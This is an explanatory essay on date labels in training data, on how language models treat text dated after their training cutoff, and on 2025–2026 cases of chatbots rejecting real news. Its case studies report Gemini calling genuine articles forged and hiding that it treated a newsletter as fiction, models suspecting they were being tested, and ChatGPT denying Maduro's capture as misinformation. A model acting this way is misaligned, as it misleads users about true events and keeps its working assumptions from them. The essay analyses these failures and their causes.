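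Training can also keep periods apart without written labels. In *TiMoE*, Faro, Fan and colleagues (2025) pretrained separate components on two-year slices of text from 2013 to 2024. The system switches off every component whose slice ends after the date a question is about. This reduced the use of later knowledge by up to 15% on their test, but it relies on correct dates for both the documents and the question.

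### Three dates for one document

Suppose a local newspaper predicts on 3 June 2024 (the date of writing) that the town's voters will approve a new bridge on 10 June (the date of the event). The voters reject it, and a crawler fetches the article in March 2025 (the date of collection).

An article about an event that was written beforehand but collected afterwards is a forecast, but its collection date would make it look like a report. A developer who labelled documents with their collection dates could therefore present old predictions to a model as if people had written them after the result.

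A document's collection date is a better estimate of its publication date for some sources than for others. *Infini-News* (2026), which presents 1.3 billion articles from Common Crawl's news archive, reports that the crawler fetched most of them in the month they were published. The collection date is a reasonable estimate for these articles, though a delay of a few days could still date a forecast after the event it predicts. In general web crawls, which keep returning to old pages, the collection date may be wrong by many years.

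A text's publication date can also differ from the date it was written. *SiDiaC-v.2.0* (2026), which describes a collection of Sinhala books, notes that a library may record the year of a printed edition for a text written centuries earlier.

### The same text with a different collection date

Sometimes a model receives several versions of a page with the dates attached, as when a search tool supplies them. Oh, Jwa and colleagues (2026), in *Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA*, tested whether the collection date alone could change the answer. They gave models two versions of a Wikipedia page, each with the date of the version and a date of collection. One question asked which team the ice hockey player Jordan Harris played for on 16 July 2025:

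| | Older version | Newer version |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Columbus Blue Jackets | Boston Bruins |
| Date of version | 30 August 2024 | 8 July 2025 |
| Collected, first test | 17 July 2025 | 16 July 2025 |
| Collected, second test | 16 July 2025 | 17 July 2025 |

The right answer is the Boston Bruins whichever version of the page is labelled with the question's date, because fetching an old version later does not update it. Yet across 595 pages, putting that date on the older version instead of the newer one lowered the accuracy of five open models by 37.6 to 51.4 percentage points. Microsoft's Phi-4 fell from 51.0% to 3.7%. The models mostly switched to the older version's answer.

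Telling the models not to choose by collection date hardly helped. On a separate set of 128 pages, they still lost 37.9 to 50.8 points. With invented people and organisations, the loss exceeded 90 points, so the effect does not require memorised facts about real ones.

The models seem more likely to choose a version whose collection date matches the question's date. Changing a collection date from the day after the question to the day before it reduced the loss to between 29.0 and 39.6 points on a subset of the pages, which shows that the models were not simply choosing the version collected first. Swaps between dates months after the question changed accuracy by no more than about six points. The largest losses therefore depend on the researchers having assigned dates on or near the question's date, and the study does not estimate how often such dates occur in real systems.

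Reasoning before answering reduced the loss for Qwen3.5 35B from 30.1 to 11.1 points. Two leading models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, changed by at most 2.3 points on the Wikipedia pages. With high reasoning effort, both answered every question about invented facts correctly. At low effort, Claude lost 14.1 points on these questions, mainly because it added text to correct answers and the strict scoring rejected them.

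Conflicting versions cause errors even without collection dates. Özer and Yıldız (2025), in *Question Answering under Temporal Conflict*, gave Llama 3.1 70B old Wikipedia pages for questions it had already answered correctly without help. Its accuracy fell to 83% with the page closest to the date the question asked about, and to 76% with the latest page, which often listed later answers too. Oh and colleagues found that accuracy on questions about the earlier date rose by 15.0 to 30.9 points when a program selected the right version before passing any text to the model. The program needs the date of each version to do this.

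Both studies put dates and documents in the prompt, so neither shows what happens when a model is trained on labelled text. A model that had seen millions of collection dates in pretraining might learn how little they reveal about a page's content. The open models' errors suggest that developers should not assume a model can tell what a date means from its field name.

### Wrong and forged labels

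A crawler records the address and the time of its own visit, but the publication date usually comes from the page. *ReGKG-2025* (2026), a reconstruction of missing records in a news database, found 8,062 pages, 2.9% of its records, that a web archive had captured before their stated time of publication. Errors in extracting the time or later changes to the page could explain the mismatch. Comparing the stated date with the crawl date can reveal a label that is too late, as when a forecast is dated long after its event, but not one that is too early, which could make a report look like an accurate forecast.

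Catalogue dates can also be wrong. In *Wieszcz-XIX*, Kocur (2026) collected Polish texts published from 1800 to 1918 to train models with no later knowledge. He checked 3,978 documents individually and found 13 scans from collections of modern, copyrighted editions, none of which the catalogue's date field had revealed. Years mentioned in the text were also unreliable. A document from 1908 mentioned a loan that would run until 1968, a humorous story from 1905 was set in 1953, and scanning software had turned 1289 into 1989. Using several checks together, Kocur estimates that later text makes up at most 0.38% of the corpus from the transcribed literary source. Careful work can therefore keep date errors low, at least for a corpus of about 300,000 documents.

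People can also forge labels to exploit what a model has learned. Gao and colleagues improved their model's answers by adding the address of a quiz site that does not exist, so a label can work without being genuine. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026), which found that models for images and text favour some news brands over others, warns that people could use a trusted brand to pass off unreliable content. Krasheninnikov and colleagues write that a bad source could look reliable if widespread conspiracy theories agree with it. In their experiment with tags that were 95% reliable, the model absorbed even false definitions when they came with the tag it had learned to treat as reliable.

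The case for labelling documents by date is stronger than the case for labelling them by reputation. A correct date of writing doesn't require anyone to judge which sources are good, and comparing it with the date of an event separates forecasts from reports. It would be safer to record the dates of writing and collection separately, and to leave the date of writing blank when it is unknown, than to substitute the date of the crawl. News articles and encyclopaedia versions often have usable dates, but many blanks would remain, usually for the undated copies and reposts that most need a label.

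## Text dated after the model's training data

A document can carry a date later than anything a model saw in training. A user may paste in last week's news, or ask for the front page of a newspaper from 2050. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) argues that a model given such a date may predict what someone today would write under it, rather than what will happen. The argument is mainly theoretical, and there is still little evidence for it.

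### A camera pointed at the web

Hubinger and colleagues take their camera metaphor from *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a report by Christiano and colleagues. The report describes a system that predicts what a security camera in a vault will show. If a thief steals the diamond from the vault and places a screen showing the diamond in front of the lens, the system can predict every frame correctly without revealing the theft.

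Events reach a language model's training data through several steps. People write about them, some of that writing goes online, a crawler fetches it, and filters discard part of it. The model learns to predict the text that remains. A prompt is therefore evidence only that a certain text exists, not that its contents are true. If the prompt is a headline about a coup, the best prediction is whatever usually follows such headlines, including those in novels.

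Language models are usually trained on documents from different years in no particular order. The model therefore has to estimate when a document was collected, and it is unclear whether it will allow for dates later than any in its training data.

### The future or an imitation of it

Suppose a crawler stopped in December 2023 and the model now receives a page headed 3 May 2050. If *q* is the probability that the page really comes from 2050, the best prediction is

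P(next token | page) = *q* × P(next token | page, written in 2050) + (1 − *q*) × P(next token | page, written by 2023)

Every page in the corpus dated after the training data was collected is a story, a projection or an error. A model that has learned this will put *q* near zero and continue the page as if it had been written in 2023 and given a false date. Hubinger and colleagues describe this as simulating a counterfactual present, a version of today's world in which the unusual page exists.

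Past years are easier for a model to reason about. A large corpus contains both Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, published in 1949, and newspapers from 1984, so a model can learn how an imagined 1984 differs from a reported one. It can't make this comparison for 2050, because the corpus contains only imagined versions of that year.

Hubinger and colleagues care about the difference because they hoped to ask a model for AI safety research from 2050. A model predicting a counterfactual present would produce only what researchers could plausibly write now, or a parody of it. But they don't commit to which is better to aim for, because a model predicting the real 2050 might imitate dangerous AI systems that exist by then.

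Hubinger and colleagues also raise the counterargument that a model could reasonably expect its training data to be extended, because the data contains text from many dates and nothing in it marks the last one. Developers do extend it, as they did with the later copy of Stack Exchange in OLMo 2's data. This is a good reason to put *q* well above zero for a page dated a few months after the data ends, especially since the data contains little text from its final months, which makes the end date uncertain. It is a much weaker reason to do so for a page dated 2050. Hubinger and colleagues' best guess was still that the models of the time mostly simulated counterfactual presents.

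*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model with 13 billion parameters trained on English text from before 1931. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports the model's description of 2026, in which iron railways cross Europe and steamships link London and New York in ten days. The fastest liners already crossed the Atlantic in about five days in 1930, so this isn't a sensible extrapolation from the end of the data. It reads more like a prophecy in a Victorian magazine, which may be the kind of text in the corpus that discusses the distant future. But it is one answer from one chat model, and a small model may be bad at forecasting anyway.

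### An informal test with newspaper articles

Hubinger and colleagues gave newspaper article excerpts to text-davinci-002, an early GPT-3.5 model, and asked whether they were authentic. The model often accepted an article with an earlier date but rejected the same article when it was dated after 2022, even when nothing else in the text indicated a particular year.

The effect did not consistently grow as the date got later. The model might reject an article dated 2050 and accept the same article dated 2100. It also missed obvious clues, accepting an article about the Democrats' success in midterm elections dated to an odd-numbered year, which has no midterms, and one about snow in New York dated to July.

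These mistakes make the result harder to interpret. A model that misses snow in July probably isn't comparing the article with a detailed picture of the world on that date, and it may have reacted to an unfamiliar number. The test was anecdotal, with no counts reported, and text-davinci-002 had already been post-trained, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining. Hubinger and colleagues say only that they "weakly believe" GPT-3.5 treats text about the future as fiction. They removed an example from their paper in which a future date seemed to improve the model's output, because further tests convinced them that the effect wasn't clearly real.

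They also noticed that GPT-3.5 tended to use "today" to mean the actual present when they asked it to write from a future date. That fits later experiments by van Adrichem and colleagues, in which a year in the system prompt often failed to change a model's verb tenses.

### Evidence from newer models

No published study appears to have repeated the newspaper test on newer models, but a suitable method exists. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) describes an experiment that changed every year mentioned in 190 documents to 2026 and ran the same detectors on both versions. It also ran the unchanged text twice to measure how often a verdict changes by chance, a control that the GPT-3.5 test lacked. However, the detectors judged whether a human or an AI wrote each text, not whether it was authentic. In a separate check, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol identified who wrote 200 stories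 dated after their training data about as well as they did for other fiction, so a late date evidently doesn't disrupt every judgement about a text.

*ChatGPT Can Predict the Future when it Tells Stories* (Pham and Cunningham, 2024) reports mid-2023 tests of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, whose training data ended in September 2021, on events in 2022. When asked directly for predictions, the models did poorly on the Academy Awards and refused to forecast inflation. The researchers then asked for fictional scenes set after the events, such as a speech in which the chairman of the US Federal Reserve reads out the past year's figures. GPT-4's scenes named the right winners of the four acting awards in 42% to 100% of attempts but failed on best picture.

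A text framed as fiction can therefore contain a good forecast, so a model that treats a future date as fictional may still draw on what it knows about likely outcomes. The invented inflation figures were closer to what American consumers expected in surveys than to actual inflation. This is consistent with the model writing from the standpoint of 2021, but a sincere forecast made that year would probably have been too low as well. A small amount of later text in the training data might partly explain the awards results, although the models could not name the winner of the 2022 college basketball championship.

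Fact-checking studies address authenticity more directly, but most don't isolate the effect of the date. *RealFactBench* (2025) reports that accuracy drops sharply on claims from after a model's cutoff, but this could reflect missing knowledge rather than a tendency to reject claims because of their late dates. Models can also be biased towards rejection for other reasons. *Evaluating open-source Large Language Models for automated fact-checking* (2025) found that open models were much worse at confirming true news than at recognising fake news, even with a relevant fact-checking article in the prompt. In *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* (2026), DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.2 called genuine entertainment news fake more often than genuine hard news, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash showed no such difference.

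Models can also leave a recent claim undecided. *LiveFact* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models on 4,392 claims built from 737 news events of November 2025, giving them only the evidence available up to a set day. With evidence only up to three days before the event, "ambiguous" was the right answer for 3,698 of the claims, and the more capable models often chose it. This task is easier than judging a lone article because the prompt supplied evidence and offered "ambiguous" as a third answer.

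### When true news looks invented

A model may also discount a text because the events it describes are unlikely. Hubinger and colleagues argue that if an observation is surprising enough, the model may assign a higher probability to the text being a prompt, written to test or steer the model, than to the events having happened. Training data increasingly contain such prompts, so the model has examples to compare the text with.

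The following numbers are invented. A model receives what looks like a news article from two months after the end of its data. The article reports, truthfully, that a country's parliament has abolished the national currency overnight. The model considers three explanations, and gives each an updated probability proportional to

P(explanation) × P(this story | explanation)

| Explanation | Probability before reading the story | Share of such texts that tell this story | Probability afterwards |
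|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine report | 94% | 1 in 10 million | 6% |
| Fiction or satire | 5% | 1 in 100,000 | 31% |
| Test prompt | 1% | 1 in 10,000 | 63% |

The model's probability that the article is genuine falls from nearly 100% to nearly zero, because people who invent stories choose dramatic events far more often than such events occur. A dull story, such as a small rise in interest rates, raises the probability instead. If the story appears in one in 1,000 genuine reports and one in 10,000 texts of the other two kinds, the probability that the article is genuine rises to over 99%.

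The arithmetic is correct, so any error is in the estimates. Newspapers would cover a real event of this size heavily for weeks, and a model could easily fail to account for that when it estimates what share of genuine reports tell this story. If the true share were ten times higher, the probability that the report is genuine would be 39% instead of 6%.

More evidence helps a model rule out fiction, but it helps less in ruling out a test. Suppose the model finds a second article that confirms the first. It would find one 90% of the time if the event were real, 1% of the time if the first article were fiction, and 50% of the time if it were part of a test, since the test's designer can write both articles. The probability of fiction falls to 1%, but the probability of a genuine report reaches only 14%, and the probability of a test rises to 85%. Hubinger and colleagues think the fiction problem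 can be solved with enough further observations, such as seeing the same document on several days and reading about it in reliable sources. They are less confident about solving the problem of a model suspecting that the text is a prompt.

Language models need not carry out this calculation explicitly, but pretraining experiments confirm that later events look improbable to them. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained a model on text from 1700 to 1913 and measured its surprise at descriptions of 2,344 historical events:

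surprise = −log₂ P(description) / length in bytes

Surprise rose around the cutoff and stayed higher for later events, but it was roughly flat for Llama 3.1 8B, whose training data cover nearly the whole period. An increase of only 0.1 bits per byte makes a 100-byte description about a thousand times less probable. Some of the rise may come from unfamiliar vocabulary, since a model trained only on text up to 1913 would assign a low probability to any sentence about television, whatever it reported.

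Current models sometimes suspect that they are being tested. *SayDo* (2026), a safety benchmark for robot control, reports signs of this suspicion in 19% of hazardous single-turn tasks where the model's reasoning was visible, and *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) notes that it can be reasonable when a scenario is unlikely in real use. *Fact-checking AI-generated news reports* (2025) found GPT-4o "quite uncertain about recent events that are unlikely", though the news stories in that study were false. Deployed chatbots have also dismissed true stories as fiction.

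Developers could try to make prompts indistinguishable from genuine documents. Hubinger and colleagues doubt that this would work, because some things, such as the prime factors of a very large number, are easier to check than to fake. They prefer a model that recognises that it has been given a prompt and still predicts what would follow if the prompt's contents were true. They point out that developers need this behaviour anyway, because a model that only predicted how the prompt might continue would be of little use.

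### Training on dates in order

Hubinger and colleagues propose two ways to make a model predict the future when it sees a future date. One is to train on documents in chronological order, so that the model has always trained only on earlier text and has to predict what comes next. A page from next week would then resemble the pages it saw throughout training.

They question how far ahead such a model would learn to predict. Ten years of text split into yearly batches contain only nine steps from one year to the next. Daily batches contain more than 3,600 steps, but each reaches just one day ahead, which may not prepare a model to make predictions about 2050. If the batches were web crawls, as in TiC-LM, many of the pages at each step would also be old.

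Later projects apply a similar idea after pretraining. *Time-R1* (2025) describes further training a model with a 2023 cutoff on 2024 news, where it had to predict each event's date from a headline and summary. *FutureWorld* (2026) uses real outcomes to reward a model's predictions. Its benchmark prompts also include instructions not to worry about apparent conflicts in time and not to reply that it "cannot predict the future". Both methods teach a model to forecast on request, but a model could do this well and still mistake a real article published after its training data ends for fiction.

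### Honest date labels

The other proposal is to label every training document with its true date and web address, then give the model a label with a future date. Hubinger and colleagues suggest placing the labels at random points in the text. Researchers could then stop at any point in a document and have the model predict the label, which would show what date it had inferred.

A date label is only an observation to the model, and it could be wrong or forged. If some training pages are mislabelled, a model may treat a "2050" label as another mistake. Hubinger and colleagues therefore want developers to commit, as visibly as possible, to using only genuine labels in training. A false date in a later prompt should then do no harm if the model has learned to predict its training data specifically, but they acknowledge that it might instead learn to predict any text that resembles that data.

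Text is hard to date accurately, as errors in news and library dates show. Luo and colleagues filtered books by a catalogue date that, for journals and other series, could be the year the series began. Some volumes from after 1913 therefore passed the filter, and the researchers traced the model's knowledge of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 to this error. Levine and colleagues list a harder case, in which an old book has an introduction or footnotes written decades later, so no single date is right for the whole text.

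Even if every training document were correctly labelled with its date, the labels would stop where the training data ends, and a model would have to extrapolate to later dates. The T5 model trained with year prefixes became less confident about years after its training data. That is sensible for a forecast, but the researchers did not test whether the model would accept a news report labelled with one of those years as genuine.

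## Chatbots that rejected real news

In November 2025 and January 2026, widely used chatbots told people that recent events had never happened or that true accounts of them were fake. Hubinger and colleagues' argument predicts such mistakes, since a surprising text with a late date can look more like fiction or a test than like news. Journalists mostly blamed the age of the training data. Old data explains why the models lacked information about the events, but it doesn't fully explain why they denied them, because other systems with similarly old data answered correctly.

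### Gemini 3 and the year 2025

Google released its Gemini 3 model on 18 November 2025. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who helped found OpenAI, had access a day early and told the model the date. According to the news site BusinessGhana, it replied that he was trying to trick it. Karpathy showed it news articles, images and Google search results. It dismissed them as AI-generated and described the "dead giveaways" in the pictures. He wrote that it pointed to tiny details in image thumbnails and argued that real Wikipedia entries were fake.

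Karpathy then realised he had forgotten to turn on the model's search tool. With search on, the model checked the headlines he had shown it, such as the delay of the video game Grand Theft Auto VI, and accepted that the year was 2025. It apologised and wrote that its "internal clock was wrong".

Without search, the model could not confirm that the articles were real, and it could have told Karpathy that. Instead, it listed specific details in genuine pictures as signs of forgery, and a user without his background might have taken this for expert analysis.

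The evidence from the search tool probably made the difference because of its source, since much of the content was the same. Users can fake a screenshot more easily than the results of a search tool. It is sensible for a model to give its own search results more weight, but not to treat everything a user uploads as forged.

The incident is weaker evidence about training data than it looks. BusinessGhana attributes the mistake to pretraining data that ended in 2024, but Karpathy suspected that he was using an earlier version of the model with an outdated system prompt. If that prompt gave an old date, the model put its developer's instructions ahead of a user's claim, as developers usually intend. Van Adrichem and colleagues cite the case as an example of harm from errors about the current time, and their experiments show how strongly a system prompt can influence the year a model outputs.

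### Doubts with search results in hand

Later examples are harder to blame on a missing tool or an old prompt. Gemini 3 writes out intermediate reasoning before it answers, and Google shows users summaries of this reasoning, some of which users have published.

One user asked Gemini 3 to edit a newsletter about recent events in AI. The system prompt gave the correct date, 18 November 2025, but the summary of the model's reasoning called the newsletter a "purely fictional scenario" and placed OpenAI's GPT-5, which was already on sale, in an imagined future. The model then planned to edit for flow and internal consistency. The suggestions it returned gave the user no hint that it was treating the newsletter as fiction. Another user reported similar doubts in a substantial fraction of programming sessions, sometimes about web search results.

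In February 2026, a different user published summaries from four questions about current affairs:

| Question | How the reasoning summary interpreted the material |
|---|---|
| Who leads the US Department of War? | News dated 2026 suggested "alternate reality or satire" |
| Which language models are at the frontier? | GPT-5.2 and Grok 4 were speculative models |
| Did the vice president host a show from the White House? | The search results were almost certainly simulated |
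| What are the most surprising events of 2026 so far? | The user probably wanted a forecast written as news |

In the third case, the summary listed the date in the prompt, 12 February 2026, as further evidence of a test. A developer who supplies the date to correct a model's assumption about the present could therefore make the model more likely to treat the prompt as a test. In the fourth, the model's plan was to frame the date as the present, describe what had occurred, and then list scheduled events, which could result in an answer that presents forecasts as facts.

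The user found the final answers nearly always reasonable. The answer to the first question, for example, correctly named Pete Hegseth. The main drawback was the time and text the model used to work through an elaborate hypothetical.

Users chose which summaries to publish, so the published ones don't show how often this happens. But the February user found an example with the first question they tried, which suggests that it wasn't very rare. Google may also have changed the wording when condensing the text. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) includes a similar case outside Gemini, in which an Anthropic model took several websites' agreement on 2026 dates as a sign that the sites were simulated.

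### What larger tests found

*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six chatbots on same-day news from 9 to 22 February 2026, a period that includes the date in those summaries. The researchers generated 2,100 multiple-choice questions from BBC articles in six languages, stated the date in the questions and left web search on. Gemini 3 Flash answered 95.6% correctly, Gemini 3 Pro 93.7%, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 90.4% and GPT-5 85.0%.

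Most of the 1,497 wrong answers came from searches that found nothing useful or a source with different details. In 123 cases, a model overrode what it had retrieved with its own reasoning or earlier beliefs, and in 27 it confused timeframes or gave outdated information. Together, these cases make up 1.2% of all 12,600 answers, so models rarely rejected retrieved news outright in this test.

However, the test can't measure how often a model thought the news was invented. Each question offered five options, and a model can choose the right one even if its reasoning calls the whole story a simulation. The multiple-choice format also raises the chatbots' scores. When the researchers removed the options from a separate day's questions, accuracy fell by 16 to 17 percentage points.

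Asking directly about authenticity gives a much worse result. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *One Fabrication Is Enough*, showed four newer models single news passages from 2026, gave the date and asked whether each passage was fabricated:

| Model | Genuine news called fabricated | Invented articles called fabricated |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68.1% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 53.3% | 100% |
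| GPT-5.6 | 41.7% | 100% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 19.9% | 91.8% |

On average, the models flagged 97.9% of the invented articles and 45.7% of the genuine ones. If one article in a hundred were invented, then out of 10,000 articles the models would correctly flag about 98 and wrongly flag about 4,524, so only about 2% of their flags would be right. When told that exactly one of five passages was fabricated, the models picked it out 94% of the time, so they had some ability to tell invented passages from genuine ones but lacked a sensible threshold for calling a passage fake.

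When Zhang and Stadie asked for a forecast instead, the models questioned an invented event in only 4–6% of their written explanations. Models are therefore much more likely to express doubt when the prompt raises the question of whether something is real. This may have contributed to Karpathy's experience, since each new piece of evidence he offered raised that question.

The result for Gemini 3.7 Flash comes from a different test than Karpathy's, but it shows that a later Gemini model still can't reliably recognise genuine recent news on its own. Google DeepMind's interpretability team found that Gemini models, including 3.1 Pro, often interpreted contrived test scenarios as puzzles or simulations. Those scenarios were in fact artificial, so the finding doesn't show how often Gemini makes the same judgement about real ones.

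### Four answers about Nicolás Maduro

On 3 January 2026, US forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, in a night raid on Caracas. About eight hours after the raid began, journalists asked the free versions of four chatbots why the United States had invaded Venezuela and captured Maduro, a question that presupposed the event had happened. WIRED's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro. ChatGPT Disagrees* describes the answers.

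| System | Stated cutoff | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.1) | September 2024 | Denied the capture and blamed confusion over misleading headlines |
| Perplexity (model unknown) | Unknown | Denied the capture and suggested misinformation or hypothetical scenarios |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | January 2025 | Found nothing up to its cutoff, then searched and gave a summary with ten news sources |
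| Gemini 3 | January 2025 | Confirmed the capture, with 15 sources |

WIRED calls the denials expected behaviour because the models' training data ended before the raid. Even GPT-5.2, a more advanced OpenAI model, has a training cutoff of August 2025, too early for its data to include the capture. These cutoffs explain why none of the systems could answer from memory, but not why two of them answered correctly, since the training data for those two also ended before the raid.

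Gemini's answer also shows how much circumstances affect whether a model accepts real news. Less than seven weeks after a version of Gemini 3 disputed the year with Karpathy, Gemini 3 accepted far stranger news once it had sources. It may still have treated the raid as a hypothetical in its reasoning, as in the February summaries, but it gave the user a correct answer.

### Why a chatbot may not search

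Chatbots that can search the web don't do so for every question. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism explains why in *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (*Columbia Journalism Review*, 2026). Searching uses more computing power and makes the user wait, so automated routing systems determine when to search based on the prompt and its context. Companies don't disclose how these systems work. A router may fail to trigger a search even when the model's training data aren't enough to answer the question.

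WIRED's question could have misled a router in this way because it contained no word such as "today" or "latest" and named a country and a president that appear often in older text. When the model itself decides whether to search, it may treat the end of its training data as the present and therefore not search for the newer information that could correct this error.

Perplexity's chatbot failed after its system classified the question as "likely fraud" and sent it to a lower-tier model, a company spokesman told WIRED. Perplexity did not explain the classification, but the question may have looked suspicious because the event was so surprising. If so, the system gave fewer resources to a question that especially needed checking.

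When the Tow Center asked ChatGPT the question again on 5 January, it searched and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so CJR blames inconsistent decisions about when to search. Commenters on Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro* reported correct answers from ChatGPT on the afternoon of the raid. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news* that OpenAI had apparently patched the problem within a couple of hours.

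All three accounts suggest that something other than the model's training had changed. They can't show whether the router behaves differently from one request to the next, OpenAI made a manual correction, or ChatGPT began to search once the story was widely reported. Any correction may have been incomplete. *Arguing with a gaslighting chatbot* (2026), a post on the personal blog In That Howling Infinite, describes one user's conversation in April, three months after the news broke, in which ChatGPT still disputed Maduro's capture.

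CJR also objects to WIRED's phrase "expected behaviour". It argues that a company that advertises up-to-date answers has sold a defective product if its chatbot fails to search when asked a plain question about current events. This seems right. WIRED's advice to remember that chatbots may be stuck in the past is useful, but a user can't see whether a router has triggered a search.

### Three errors in one denial

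ChatGPT's answer combined three errors that are worth separating, because each has a different remedy.

It wrote that Maduro "is still in power", treating the end of its training data as the present. Gemini made the same error when it insisted to Karpathy that 2025 had not begun. The date he gave, in November 2025, was to be expected for a model with a January 2025 cutoff, given the usual delay between training and use.

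ChatGPT also wrote that the capture "didn't happen". Its training data contained no report of the event, and it treated this silence as proof. Silence in the data is evidence against an event only to the extent that the data would otherwise have mentioned it:

odds after silence = odds before × P(silence if it happened) / P(silence if it did not)

Suppose a model's data end in September 2024 and a user asks whether a president was captured in 2015. If it had happened, thousands of pages would have mentioned it, so the chance of finding no report in the data might be one in a million. Finding none would then lower the odds that it happened by a factor of a million. If the user asks about a capture in January 2026, the probability of finding no report is 1 whether or not it happened, so the odds don't change. For events in the last weeks before the cutoff, when few reports have accumulated,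 finding none lowers the odds by a smaller factor.

Such captures are rare, so the odds of one may still be low even before considering the lack of reports in the training text. A model without search could reasonably have called the event unlikely, but not denied it outright. Claude's first sentences came much closer to the right form. It wrote that it had no information about a capture and that this "hasn't happened as of my knowledge cutoff in January 2025". Because that denial is dated, it can be true even if the event takes place a year later.

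The date has to be precise enough, though. In an example from Pęzik and colleagues, the model's reply is that the boxer George Foreman "is still alive as of 2025", but he died on 21 March of that year. The reply would have been accurate if it had named the month in which the model's data ended. CJR is too generous in calling Perplexity's answer technically accurate because it described Maduro as president "as of late 2025". The same answer also stated, without any date, that there had been no invasion leading to his capture.

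ChatGPT's third error was to attribute the user's question to misinformation. It treated surprising information as a sign of deception, as Gemini did with Karpathy's articles. This error does the most harm to a user who is right, because it gives them a reason to distrust accurate sources. It can also accompany a correct answer, as in the February summaries, where Gemini flagged possible deception or satire but still named the correct official.

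### Weighing the causes

Training on a mix of forecasts and reported fact could produce all three errors, because it could lead a model to associate late dates with made-up events. The words "satire" and "alternate reality" in Gemini's reasoning fit this explanation. But the mix can't explain why four systems that presumably learned from broadly similar web text gave such different answers about Maduro.

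Training models to resist false premises could explain the confident tone. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) studied Tülu 3, an assistant whose post-training data are public, in *Chunky Post-Training*. The data include about 11,000 examples that teach it to push back against users. About 250 of these reject questions with false premises about inventions, such as when James Watt invented the airplane. The finished model also rejected true premises, replying that Benjamin Franklin did not invent the lightning rod.

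Murray and colleagues then retrained the model on data with fewer examples of rejecting false inventions, or more examples of correct answers about true ones, and it rejected fewer true facts. This is good causal evidence that finetuning a model to reject false inventions can also make it reject true facts. WIRED's question had a similar form, since it presupposed the disputed event. The same researchers also searched for unwarranted contradictions in commercial models and found them in 23% of the final test cases for GPT-5.1, the version of ChatGPT that WIRED used, and in 12% for Gemini 3. They deliberately looked for prompts that cause failures, so these rates don't represent everyday use. Nobody has shown that OpenAI's training data caused the Maduro denial.

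Training on artificial tasks that resemble tests may be another cause, as Gemini's talk of simulations suggests. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes an evaluation in which the model flagged an email timestamp two hours later than expected as a possible "simulation artifact". The scenario was set in November 2024, so the date in the prompt was probably fictional. If many training tasks also had made-up dates, a model could learn that a date in a prompt is poor evidence of the real date.

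Google also reviewed samples of the model's reasoning during training. In contradictory or impossible situations, Gemini sometimes expressed frustration, and in one case wrote "My trust in reality is fading". This shows that such reasoning occurred during training, but not that training rewarded it. The user with the newsletter suspected that training had rewarded it, and found that Gemini estimated a 10% to 65% chance that it was being evaluated even during a casual coding task. Late dates are a less likely explanation for that estimate, because a coding task needs no recent news. However, the user had asked for the probability, which may have prompted the suspicion.

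Product design is the best-supported immediate cause of the Maduro answers. ChatGPT went from denial to a correct answer too quickly to have been retrained, and Perplexity acknowledged that it had misrouted the question. Product design doesn't explain why ChatGPT gave a denial instead of saying that it had no information. It also can't explain the doubts expressed in Gemini's February answers, because the search tool had already run.

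The published evidence can't show whether those doubts came from the training mixture or from test-like training, since either could lead a model to use words such as "fictional" and "simulated". Google could compare how Gemini's base model and the finished assistant respond to genuine articles from before and after the end of the training data. If the base model already treated the later articles as fiction, the mixture would be responsible. If the difference appeared only after post-training, test-like tasks would be a stronger candidate. A simpler test for the effect of false-premise training on ChatGPT would be to ask it, with search off, whether the United States had captured Maduro, and compare the answers with those to WIRED's question about why it had.

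### Doubt without denial

The chatbots had some reason to be sceptical. One Slashdot commenter said that people told about the raid in advance wouldn't have believed it either. Hoaxes also appeared within hours of the real event. *Photos of Nicolás Maduro's capture by U.S. forces are AI-generated*, a fact-check by the European Broadcasting Union's Spotlight, found that viral pictures of Maduro under armed guard were fakes, some made with Google's tools.

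Models that accept whatever a user tells them are also dangerous. When Suzgun and colleagues added subtle false details to questions about real news, the most vulnerable chatbot accepted them 64% of the time. Training that only made models less suspicious could lead them to accept more false details.

The denials replaced a true account with a false one, so they did not protect anyone from a hoax. The chatbots had treated whether the photographs were real and whether the capture had happened as a single question. The fact-checkers answered the two separately, rejecting the photographs and confirming the capture. A chatbot that found a forged picture could do the same, and look for independent evidence before drawing any conclusion about the event.

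On the morning of the raid, a chatbot could have answered well by giving its training cutoff and explaining that it couldn't tell from memory whether the capture had happened. It could then have searched and reported which news organisations had confirmed the capture and when. Claude's answer was close to this. In Karpathy's first conversation, the model could not search. It could still have provisionally accepted the date it was given and discussed the articles as if they were genuine, while making clear that it couldn't verify them.

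The results from Tülu 3 suggest that developers can train a model both to accept true premises and to reject false ones. In the experiments by Murray and colleagues, adding examples of true premises made the model less likely to reject true facts, and it still rejected more than 90% of the false premises. Those facts were about old inventions, which the model could check against what it had learned in training. For news from after its training data, it would need to use a search tool or leave the question open.

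## Financial facts that GPT-5 knows and says it does not know

The chatbots that rejected real news had no data on the events they denied. A model can also deny knowing something it did learn in training. This matters for backtests, which measure a model's forecasting skill on past events. If the model learned the outcomes in training, it can answer from memory instead of forecasting, an error researchers call hindsight leakage.

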